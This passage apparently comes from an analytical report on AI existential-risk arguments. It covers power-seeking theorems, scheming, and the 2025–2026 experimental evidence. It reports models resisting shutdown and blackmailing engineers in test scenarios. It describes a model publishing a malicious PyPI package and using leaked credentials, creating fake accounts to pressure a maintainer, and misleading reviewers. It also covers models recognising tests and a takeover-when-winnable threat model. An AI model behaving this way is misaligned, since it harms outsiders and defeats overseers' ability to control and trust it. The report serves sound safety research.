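That answer shows that GPT-4o could identify what people would want, but not that it had the same goals. A system with quite different goals could give the same answer if it understood its situation, and Thorstad himself says that a system that aimed to disempower people would be unlikely to say so. His point weakens the old worry that a powerful system would follow a careless instruction too literally. It does less to answer the worry that training produces unintended goals, and experiments with current models are better evidence about that than a chat.

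Grace asks how close an AI system's values need to be to human values. People's values differ, so a system whose values fell within the human range might be no worse a ruler than a stranger. She also questions the claim that human values are fragile, meaning that leaving out one component, such as our dislike of boredom, would ruin the future. Leaving the nose off a face would ruin the face, but image generators trained on photographs hardly ever do this. Their errors are usually small, and small errors in an AI system's values might be tolerable.

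Defenders reply that a generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimiser looks for whatever scores highest. An image optimised to score as high as possible on a face detector may look nothing like a face, because the search finds the detector's mistakes. But a system that has learned to value friendship need not search for whatever would most strongly trigger its concept of a friend, just as people don't choose their friends that way. How much a small error in a system's goals matters therefore depends on how hard the system optimises, which the coherence arguments did not settle.

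### Why different goals might call for the same means

Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It has a reason to stop people turning it off, because it can't play once it is off, and a reason to take more computers, because they would help it play better. He predicted that, without very careful design, it would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading, because people can have good reason to do something, such as file a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

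Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence is that some means would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The means he discusses are survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal can give an agent reason to acquire more resources. An agent that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to recount them repeatedly, as long as checking had no downside for it.

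Bostrom also gives many exceptions. Software that can copy itself may have no reason to protect a particular machine. An agent may change its own goals so that others will trust its promises. An agent with poor technology, or with rivals as powerful as itself, may gain too little from acquiring more resources to justify the effort. His most alarming conclusions concern a superintelligence without serious rivals, which could spread through space using few resources.

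Critics have questioned individual items on his list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. This may be right about what rationality requires, but an agent deciding today whether to let someone alter its goals tomorrow still has today's goals, and will usually judge the alteration to be bad for them.

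Thorstad's main objection applies to the whole list. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would in fact pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Other reasons can outweigh a reason to want something. Bostrom's reasoning directly supports only the first of the three claims, but the argument for catastrophe needs the last.

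Grace similarly argues that taking over the universe might help her find romance, but would be far too difficult to be a sensible way of doing so. Someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game should not spend the time acquiring computers, so Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous only if it cares about games far in the future.

The best reply is that an AI system could have much less holding it back than a person does. A person who tried to seize the world would almost certainly fail, and would have to overcome a conscience. A system that could take control easily, had long-range goals and cared little about people would face neither obstacle. The inference holds for such a system, but only because the description of the system already includes the other three premises. Instrumental convergence then explains why a system with these traits would be dangerous, but doesn't make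 such a system any more likely.

### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to make the idea precise by studying agents that move between a fixed set of states, earn a reward in each, and always choose the course of action that earns the most.

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. The first shuts it down, which is a permanent end state. The second takes it to a junction from which it can reach any one of three other permanent end states. The agent maximises its average reward over the long run, so only the end state matters. If the rewards for all four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have zero probability and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The second action is therefore best three times in four. If the junction led to *n*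 end states, the second action would be best with probability *n* / (*n* + 1), which is 99 per cent when *n* is 99.

Turner and colleagues count rearrangements of rewards, so their theorem does not require the rewards to be independent. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these, and one of the other three states gets it in the remaining 18. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that for any starting set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour that action as favour the alternative. They proved this for agents concerned with average reward, in cases where the long-run outcomes available after the action include a relabelled copy of those available after the alternative, and the agent can't reach the same outcomes by another route. In the video game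 Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

The result depends on the agent's patience. If the agent in the small case cared only about the next state, it would compare shutdown with the junction, and with independent rewards, each would be equally likely to be better. The theorem also assumes that agents choose perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, largely removes this assumption by extending the result to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing some setting can redirect the agent from one outcome to another.

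### What the theorem leaves out

Developers don't draw goals at random. Suppose they train a system to accept shutdown, and 95 per cent of the goals that their training might produce give shutdown the highest reward. The second action then has a 5 per cent chance of being best, rather than 75 per cent. The theorem is still true, because 18 of the 24 arrangements favour the second action. But those 18 have a combined probability of 5 per cent, or about 0.3 per cent each, while the 6 that favour shutdown have about 16 per cent each.

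The figure of 95 per cent is invented, and the true figure could be far lower if training went badly. The theorem can't be used to estimate it, since it contains no model of training. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but suspect that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Even a 5 per cent chance that a given system would avoid shutdown would not be reassuring if developers kept training new ones. Across 20 separately trained systems with independent goals, the chance that at least one would avoid shutdown is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

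Thorstad objects to predicting an agent's choices by counting end states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does things like counting sheep. In the small case, with nine sheep-counting end states and the original three, Dreamland would be best nine times in twelve. By the reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown, most agents would choose to count sheep for ever. If that is right, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if it is wrong because an intelligent agent would see that the nine states are much alike, then the number of states was never good evidence about what an agent would do.

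He makes the same point with the example of a person who could help an old lady cross the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates more ways to rearrange the person's values so that they favour a crime, but it does not make a decent person more likely to commit one.

This criticism is right if the theorem is used as a forecast. It does not apply to Omohundro's original argument, which did not depend on counting states. His chess robot avoids shutdown because it can't play chess when it is off, and it would avoid Dreamland for the same reason. That argument applies to goals that require the agent to keep acting, and whether training produces such goals is again an empirical question.

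Showing that an agent would avoid shutdown also does not show that it would take over. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. Thorstad replies that power in their sense is only the ability to achieve a range of goals, which an agent might want in order to help people or save whales.

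### Counting the goals that training could produce

A related dispute concerns goals that would produce the same behaviour in training. In a 2023 report, Carlsmith examined the possibility that an AI system would behave well in training solely to gain power later, which he called scheming. One of his arguments is that a great many goals could give a system a reason to scheme, whereas comparatively few would make it behave well for the reasons its developers intended.

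Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same kind of reasoning predicts that neural networks should not work. Suppose a network learns the right answers to some yes-or-no questions and then faces ten new ones. It could answer them in 1,024 ways, all consistent with what it has learned, and only one is entirely correct. Judged by counting alone, the network has almost no chance of doing well. Yet trained networks often do very well, because training heavily favours some solutions over others. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting goals gives no evidence of scheming.

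They are right that nobody should treat all possible goals as equally likely. But Carlsmith mostly relied on a looser version of the argument, which he called "hazy". The claim there is only that there seem to be many routes to scheming, so without a good reason to think that training avoids them, one should take the possibility seriously. The success of neural networks on new questions does not fully answer this version, because a schemer would also do well on new questions as long as it believed that doing well served its purpose. That success does show that the biases of the training process, which researchers can study, matter far more than the number of possibilities.

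### When power is worth having

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even if an agent's goals really were random, instrumental rationality would still bias it towards some choices, including ones that leave less to chance and ones that preserve its present desires. But Gallow does not find a general tendency to seek power over people. As Thorstad reports the argument, disempowering humanity might even reduce the agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

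Tarsney defends part of the original idea in reply to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He defines an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one option lets an agent with random goals do everything another option would and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the option extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can usually still get the result its destruction would have brought by doing nothing.

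Tarsney proves that when a choice involves giving something up, as most real choices do, no ranking of options by power can predict in every case what agents with unknown goals will do. His proof uses a choice between two options, with four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. The table shows the highest expected utility that two kinds of agent can get from each option.

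| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the other wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Neither option gives both agents more power than the other option does, so a forecaster has to know something about the agent's goals.

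Tarsney's exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goals, an agent that maximises expected utility could do no better than to have such power, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. If the first superintelligent systems have a good chance of getting it, he thinks the prediction that they will try is fairly strong, unless they can already expect a very good result without it or trying would mean giving up too much. If they exist among many rivals, as powerful people do now, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting their behaviour. He thinks even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry.

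An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and will not give way, so this part of the argument depends on how far AI goals differ from ours.

### Whether such a system would succeed

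Grace disputes the usual reason to expect success, which is that humans dominate other animals through intelligence, so something more intelligent would dominate humans. She thinks this gets the source of human power wrong. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from what millions of other people discovered and shared, and from institutions that let him trade with them. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A system somewhat cleverer than any one person should therefore not be expected to outdo a whole society.

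Such a system might also lack money, legal rights and people's trust. Its human opponents would have their own AI tools. Grace observes that cleverer people do not usually rule less clever ones, and that elephants have not taken control from gnats.

These are good reasons to doubt that one slightly superhuman system could seize the world, but weaker reasons to doubt that a large number of them could. Software can be copied, and the copies could share discoveries and divide up work as people do, probably faster. Grace accepts that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating. She thinks the outcome depends on how much AI labour there is and how much of it serves the systems' own goals. A group of systems only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over, but a group as capable as a million human civilisations probably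 could. The theory of instrumental convergence does not establish where between those extremes the danger begins.

Grace's last objection is that the argument also applies to corporations. They pursue goals, and competition rewards them for it. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals people want it to have, and maximising revenue is not the same as serving humanity. Money and influence help with almost anything a corporation might want. The largest corporations can do far more than any individual. The same four steps would therefore lead to the conclusion that corporations take control of the future and leave nothing of value for people. Corporations do seek power and cause serious harm, but other institutions mostly keep them in check.

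The natural reply is that corporations differ from superintelligent AI. They consist of people, who think at human speed and can refuse orders, report crimes or resign, and their departments often work against each other. Grace answers that the argument should then mention these differences, because as it stands it applies to both. She is right, and adding them improves the argument. It then needs the premises that an AI system would be more unified than a company, would think faster, and could eventually do without human workers. Pinker denies the last of these.

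Grace concludes that enough of the gaps in the argument might be resolved in ways that make AI dangerous for existential risk to be a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could find catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. Without evidence from real systems, the argument cannot support a much stronger conclusion. It describes a way for things to go very badly, and the theory behind it is sound for an agent that has far-reaching goals, cares little about people and can take control easily. Experiments are needed to show whether training produces anything like that agent.

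## Checking the mechanism against present AI systems

The argument from goal-directed optimisation predicts human extinction, which no experiment can test directly. A system too weak to cause extinction cannot show what a stronger one would do, and nobody should test a system strong enough to cause it. Researchers can still work out what the argument implies for weaker systems and check whether those systems behave that way. The results help test the argument only if people who reject it expect different results.

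### What a test would need to include

In *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson ask what a formal model would need to test one version of the argument, that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it to the extreme. They call this claim Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They take no position on whether the claim is true.

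They illustrate their method with a rocket. Alice points it at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved before it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot test Bob's argument, however accurate it is in other ways. A much cruder model might test it, as long as the model includes the Moon's motion and the time the rocket takes to get there.

The argument about AI needs a richer model. A game with one button marked "help" and another marked "harm" is useless because it reduces the things people care about to simple labels. In the model, the system must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything around it, and at least one outcome must represent human extinction. The system also needs at least one way around its restrictions, such as acting through people, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or using something its designers did not know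 about. Whoever built the model must also have tried to make it resemble reality.

The small example in the last section, with a shutdown state and a junction leading to three other states, meets almost none of these conditions. It can show why an agent might keep its options open, but not that doing so would harm people.

Each condition makes the model harder to analyse. A rigorous proof would require experts to find a strategy for each goal and show that it is near-optimal. Experts can't do this in the real world, which meets every other condition. Experiments may require building the systems that would be dangerous. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the risk is real.

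But they also suggest that researchers could split the question into parts and study each with a simpler model. Experiments on present systems do roughly this. A test on the live internet includes real people to deceive and real restrictions, so it can show whether a system will get around those restrictions, but not whether a stronger system that did so would kill everyone.

The table lists four parts of the mechanism. Each implies a prediction about present systems that a rival account also implies, so the last column gives an observation that would help distinguish the two accounts.

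| Part of the mechanism | Prediction for present systems | Rival explanation | What would help to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable systems pursue goals consistently | They fail in the same way each time | The question misleads them in the same way each time | Whether one wrong aim shows up across many tasks |
| Goals give reasons to remove obstacles | Some resist shutdown or get around limits | They imitate fiction or misread instructions | Changing the story or the wording but not the incentive |
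| Training leaves unintended goals | They behave worse in unfamiliar situations | Training skipped those situations | Whether better training also helps in situations it never covered |
| Misaligned systems behave well while they are weak | They pass tests | They have the intended goals | Whether they behave worse when they think nobody is checking |

### Consistent errors and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the first prediction. They generally gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

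error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. A system that steadily pursued the wrong goal would show mostly bias.

Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error. For example, a model with an error of 0.10, of which 0.04 is squared bias and 0.06 is variance, would have an incoherence of 60 per cent. A better model with an error of 0.05, of which 0.01 is squared bias and 0.04 is variance, would have an incoherence of 80 per cent, even though its bias and variance are both lower.

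Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were much less coherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate.

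As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of several sizes to imitate an optimiser step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as these models grew, which suggests that they learned the objective sooner than they learned to carry out a long series of steps reliably. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

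These results are evidence against the idea that greater capability alone makes systems single-minded. Omohundro expected capable systems to find and remove their own inconsistencies, but the models in this study showed no general tendency to do so.

But a system can fail at random and still have a goal. A beginner at chess loses in many different ways while always trying to win. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, so a system that checked its own work could become more coherent without any change in its aims. The tasks also had known right answers, and the researchers saw no meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They warn that where such a gap exists, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. Forecasters of catastrophe worry most about that case, which this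 experiment did not cover.

### The shutdown and blackmail experiments of 2025

Much of the early evidence for the second prediction came from experiments in 2025 that gave models a reason to resist shutdown. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Progress* records that OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown 7 per cent of the time. This fits Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, but it also fits a model that sometimes misjudges which of two instructions takes priority. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by stating plainly that shutdown takes priority over the task. If the resistance then stops, confusion was the more likely cause. The low rate is also evidence against a strong general drive to survive, which should have produced resistance more often.

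In the blackmail experiments, models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to prevent a shutdown. According to Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of trials, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so.

In the longer paper titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded it, or the habit might have spread from some other part of training. They favour the third, that safety training at the time was almost entirely chat and had not taught the models how to behave when they could take actions of their own. On this account, the models fell back on what they had learned from human writing, so Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued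 it as science fiction often does.

They found two pieces of evidence for this. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on a large set of documents about Claude's principles, with many stories about admirable AIs, also cut one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The name result favours imitation over instrumental convergence, because shutdown would interfere with the AI's goal whatever the AI was called.

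If an AI agent blackmails someone because it is imitating fiction, the blackmail still happens, so this explanation is only partly reassuring. But it does change the forecast, because a tendency to imitate fiction need not grow as a system gets better at planning. By contrast, if the mechanistic argument is right, better planners should find more reasons to resist.

### How far good training carries over

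Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Carlsmith about whether good behaviour learned in training would survive in new situations. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on a small scale with Sonnet 4, which before their training misbehaved in 22 per cent of trials across three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to 3 per cent, and with almost three times as much of this data it fell to about 1 per cent.

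Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. This produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the AI in these conversations never had to act. The model also did better on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to match Anthropic's principles, the rate went back up to 19 per cent.

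If training only taught models to pass particular tests, advice to users should not have had this effect. But in the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on dilemmas like those in the tests, and still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A developer that looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the problem was solved.

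Other experiments have had less success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports on midtraining, an extra stage of training on documents before the stages that shape a model's behaviour. Documents written to make a model less aligned had that effect in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning and did not carry over to more realistic tests. On those tests, models trained on aligned documents scored about the same as models trained on misaligned ones. Kutasov and colleagues had found that their improvements survived later training, so the result seems to depend on the model and the data. OpenAI's result is also slightly reassuring, because the misaligned documents did no lasting harm that the tests could detect.

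*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on the claim that training leaves goals underdetermined. The researchers first trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models ended up with different values. As in the mechanistic argument, the same behavioural training can therefore produce different goals, although here the researchers chose the difference and could predict it.

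*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a December 2026 summary from the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The successes in May show, however, that training can carry over to new situations. Forecasts of catastrophe or safety depend on whether training fails badly or succeeds in the situations that matter most, and these results do not settle that.

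### Attacks on real systems in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it on.

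Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to open an account, so it tried many providers and looked for a phone number, and for cryptocurrency to buy one, before it found a disposable email service that PyPI accepted. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

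This is goal-directed behaviour in the sense used throughout this report, since the model kept adjusting to obstacles over nearly 1,900 actions. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that long tasks make AI systems behave randomly. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination with other AI agents and no attempt to hide evidence. It blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

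Anthropic tested this by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately. The copies classified 79 per cent of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, only about 1 per cent of the model's actions had included a clear statement that the system was real. Anthropic then replayed the incident from shortly before the model committed to its plan, with stronger hints that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

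Another replay suggests that momentum played a large part. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when it came three turns earlier. A reminder of the rules should be less likely to stop a system with a fixed aim of its own than one that mostly continues whatever it has been doing.

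Thorstad doubted that training errors would be large enough to cause catastrophe. For the sake of an exercise, Mythos 5 gave too little weight to strangers' losses. That is closer to the kind of error he doubted, but still far from one that would lead a system to disempower humanity.

A second set of tests makes it less likely that the behaviour was a one-off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted, but the model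 was using deception as a means to an end, even if it hid nothing from its developers.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes in its reasoning that the situation is a simulation.

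Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise and counted how often models did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. The rate was 21 per cent for the older Opus 4.6, 82 per cent for Mythos 5, 31 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. A forecaster who extrapolated the rise from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5 would have overestimated the rates for the next models, and extrapolating the fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 may underestimate later rates just as badly. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were in a test, either of which would lower the rate.

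One of Anthropic's comparisons isolates a cause. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat by rewarding it for exploiting flaws in its tasks, then put it in a simulation of another company's security incident. This version carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. Rewarding a model for cheating on tasks can therefore make it willing to attack outsiders, which nobody had asked for. This is probably the best experimental support so far for the claim that training gives systems tendencies their makers did not intend.

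### Extrapolating good behaviour

Optimists can extrapolate too. People have used AI systems for billions of tasks, the systems have mostly done what people asked, and none has tried to take over the world. Statistics seems to support this argument. If a system completes a million tasks without attempting a takeover, a standard rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the chance of an attempt on the next task is below about 3 in a million.

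Even some people who fear catastrophe accept much of this record. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" and finds it a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of a typical person. But evhub is still very worried about future models.

Others think the record is worse than it looks. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that play down problems in their work and write reports that mislead reviewers into thinking the systems achieved more than they did. This sometimes fooled even AI reviewers told to look for that kind of cheating. If this account is right, the record looks good partly because some failures went unnoticed. Lindsey also lists attempts to cover up disallowed actions among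 the recent misbehaviour of Claude and other systems, so AI systems do sometimes try to conceal what they have done, even though they did not in Anthropic's four incidents.

Test results may also mislead because models can recognise that they are being tested. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0 per cent, the best possible score, on Anthropic's tests for misalignment but had recognised that they were tests. Such a score shows that the model can tell what the testers want, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would behave if it did not know it was being tested.

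A deeper objection from forecasters of catastrophe is that a misaligned system's incentives would change once it could win. Suppose such a system values taking control at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and continued cooperation at *v*. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt has an expected value of *p*, so it should try only when *p* is greater than *v*. With *v* at 0.2, it cooperates when its chance of success is 1 per cent or 19 per cent, but attempts to take control at 21 per cent. Until then, its record would look the same as an aligned system's. The statistical rule fails here because it depends on the next task resembling the previous million.

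Human oversight could fail in a similar way. *Returning to ARC* observes that even optimists about monitoring AI usually expect monitoring to break down at some point, when people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even if an AI adviser points it out. Nobody knows when that would happen, and according to the essay, different methods might well fail at about the same time. A long record of successful monitoring gives little warning of such a breakdown.

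### When a theory explains both good and bad behaviour

The reply about incentives is logically sound, but it is open to Mechanize's complaint that nothing could refute the theory. Defenders can answer by stating their predictions in advance. The reply assumes a system that understands its situation, plans far ahead and can sustain a deception. Mythos 5 did not behave like that. It attacked strangers for no lasting gain and did not hide the evidence. Misaligned systems should also differ in how much they value continued cooperation. A system that expects its developers to replace it soon has little to lose, so it might attempt a takeover even with a poor chance of success. If misaligned systems were common, some should try too early and fail. Each year in which many capable agents operate and none makes such an attempt is therefore some evidence against the theory, though weak evidence if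 no system yet has even a poor chance of success.

Bayes' rule shows how far such evidence should move someone. Suppose a forecaster thinks it 30 per cent likely that the mechanism is right, in the sense that present training methods produce systems with lasting goals that conflict with ours. A model then behaves well in a test. If the forecaster expected this with probability 0.6 under the mechanism and 0.9 without it, the new probability is

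(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.81 = 22 per cent

If good behaviour has a probability of 0.9 either way, perhaps because the model would recognise the test, the belief stays at 30 per cent.

By the same numbers, bad behaviour in the first case would have raised the belief to 63 per cent, because it had a probability of 0.4 under the mechanism and 0.1 without it. In the second case it would have changed nothing, because its probability was 0.1 either way. If one result of a test would change the belief, the other must change it in the opposite direction, though not necessarily by as much. In the first case, good behaviour lowers the belief by 8 percentage points and bad behaviour would raise it by 33.

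Optimists make the opposite mistake when they count every success as a separate test. Ten independent results like the first would reduce an estimate of 30 per cent to less than 1 per cent. But if a model passed all ten because it recognised the tests, or because it was too weak to gain anything by failing, the last nine add almost no evidence.

How much the Mythos 5 incident should change someone's beliefs depends on the claim. One claim is that present training often produces systems that override limits to finish a task. Suppose the incident had a probability of 0.5 if this claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. A 30 per cent belief in the claim then rises to 81 per cent. For the claim about lasting goals that conflict with ours, the probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.4, because a merely reckless model could have done the same thing. A 30 per cent belief then rises only to 35 per cent. All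 four probabilities are rough judgements, but the incident is clearly much better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

To move the second belief further, a test would have to convince a misaligned model that it had a real chance of gaining control and that nobody was watching. Such tests are getting harder to build as models get better at recognising them. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Researchers can instead examine a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic tried this on Mythos 5 and found only weak signs that the model's statements about the simulation did not match its internal state.

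## Comparing the record of trends and mechanisms in past forecasts

Experiments on present AI systems have not settled the argument for catastrophe, so this section compares how well trends and mechanisms have done in past forecasts. Many long-range forecasts about technology and resources can now be checked against what happened, but most of the famous ones combine trends and mechanisms, which makes the two hard to compare. None of them can be used to estimate how often forecasts of human extinction come true.

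### A bet on the price of metals

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon bet on whether raw materials would become scarcer. Ehrlich had warned in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that population was outrunning food and resources. Simon let him pick the materials, and Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The bet covered $200 worth of each metal at its price on 29 September 1980. Ten years later, Simon would pay the difference if the basket's price had risen after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price had fallen.

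The inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. *Luck or insight?* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) reports a real fall of 36 per cent. The cheque was 58 per cent of the metals' 1980 price of $1,000, but that $1,000 was worth about $1,600 in 1990 money.

Simon thought the bet favoured extrapolation. In *The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity*, a chapter of his book *The Ultimate Resource*, he contrasts two ways to forecast scarcity. An engineer estimates how much copper is left and subtracts future use at the current rate, while an economist extends the past trend in copper's price. Simon compares the economist's method to judging a racehorse by its past races instead of having a vet inspect its bones.

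Yet Simon's own rule for extrapolating requires the forecaster to consider causes twice, first by looking for a convincing reason to expect the future to differ from the past, and then by looking for a reasonable explanation of the trend. Only overwhelming data can make up for the lack of an explanation. Simon's explanation was that new technology had more than made up for the exhaustion of the richest ores. He was therefore setting one mechanism against another. The engineer's method he criticised also extrapolates a trend, in the rate of use.

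A single decade is weak evidence for either side. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, replayed the bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2 per cent of the 98 bets, and the 1980s were among his 15 worst periods. The periods overlap, so they amount to only about ten independent decades. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, finds that the winner depends on the years and materials chosen, and that Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900. Both results can be true if prices rose in most decades but fell steeply in a few. The choice of period can change the result, as it can for METR's doubling time.

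### A simulation that people remember as a trend

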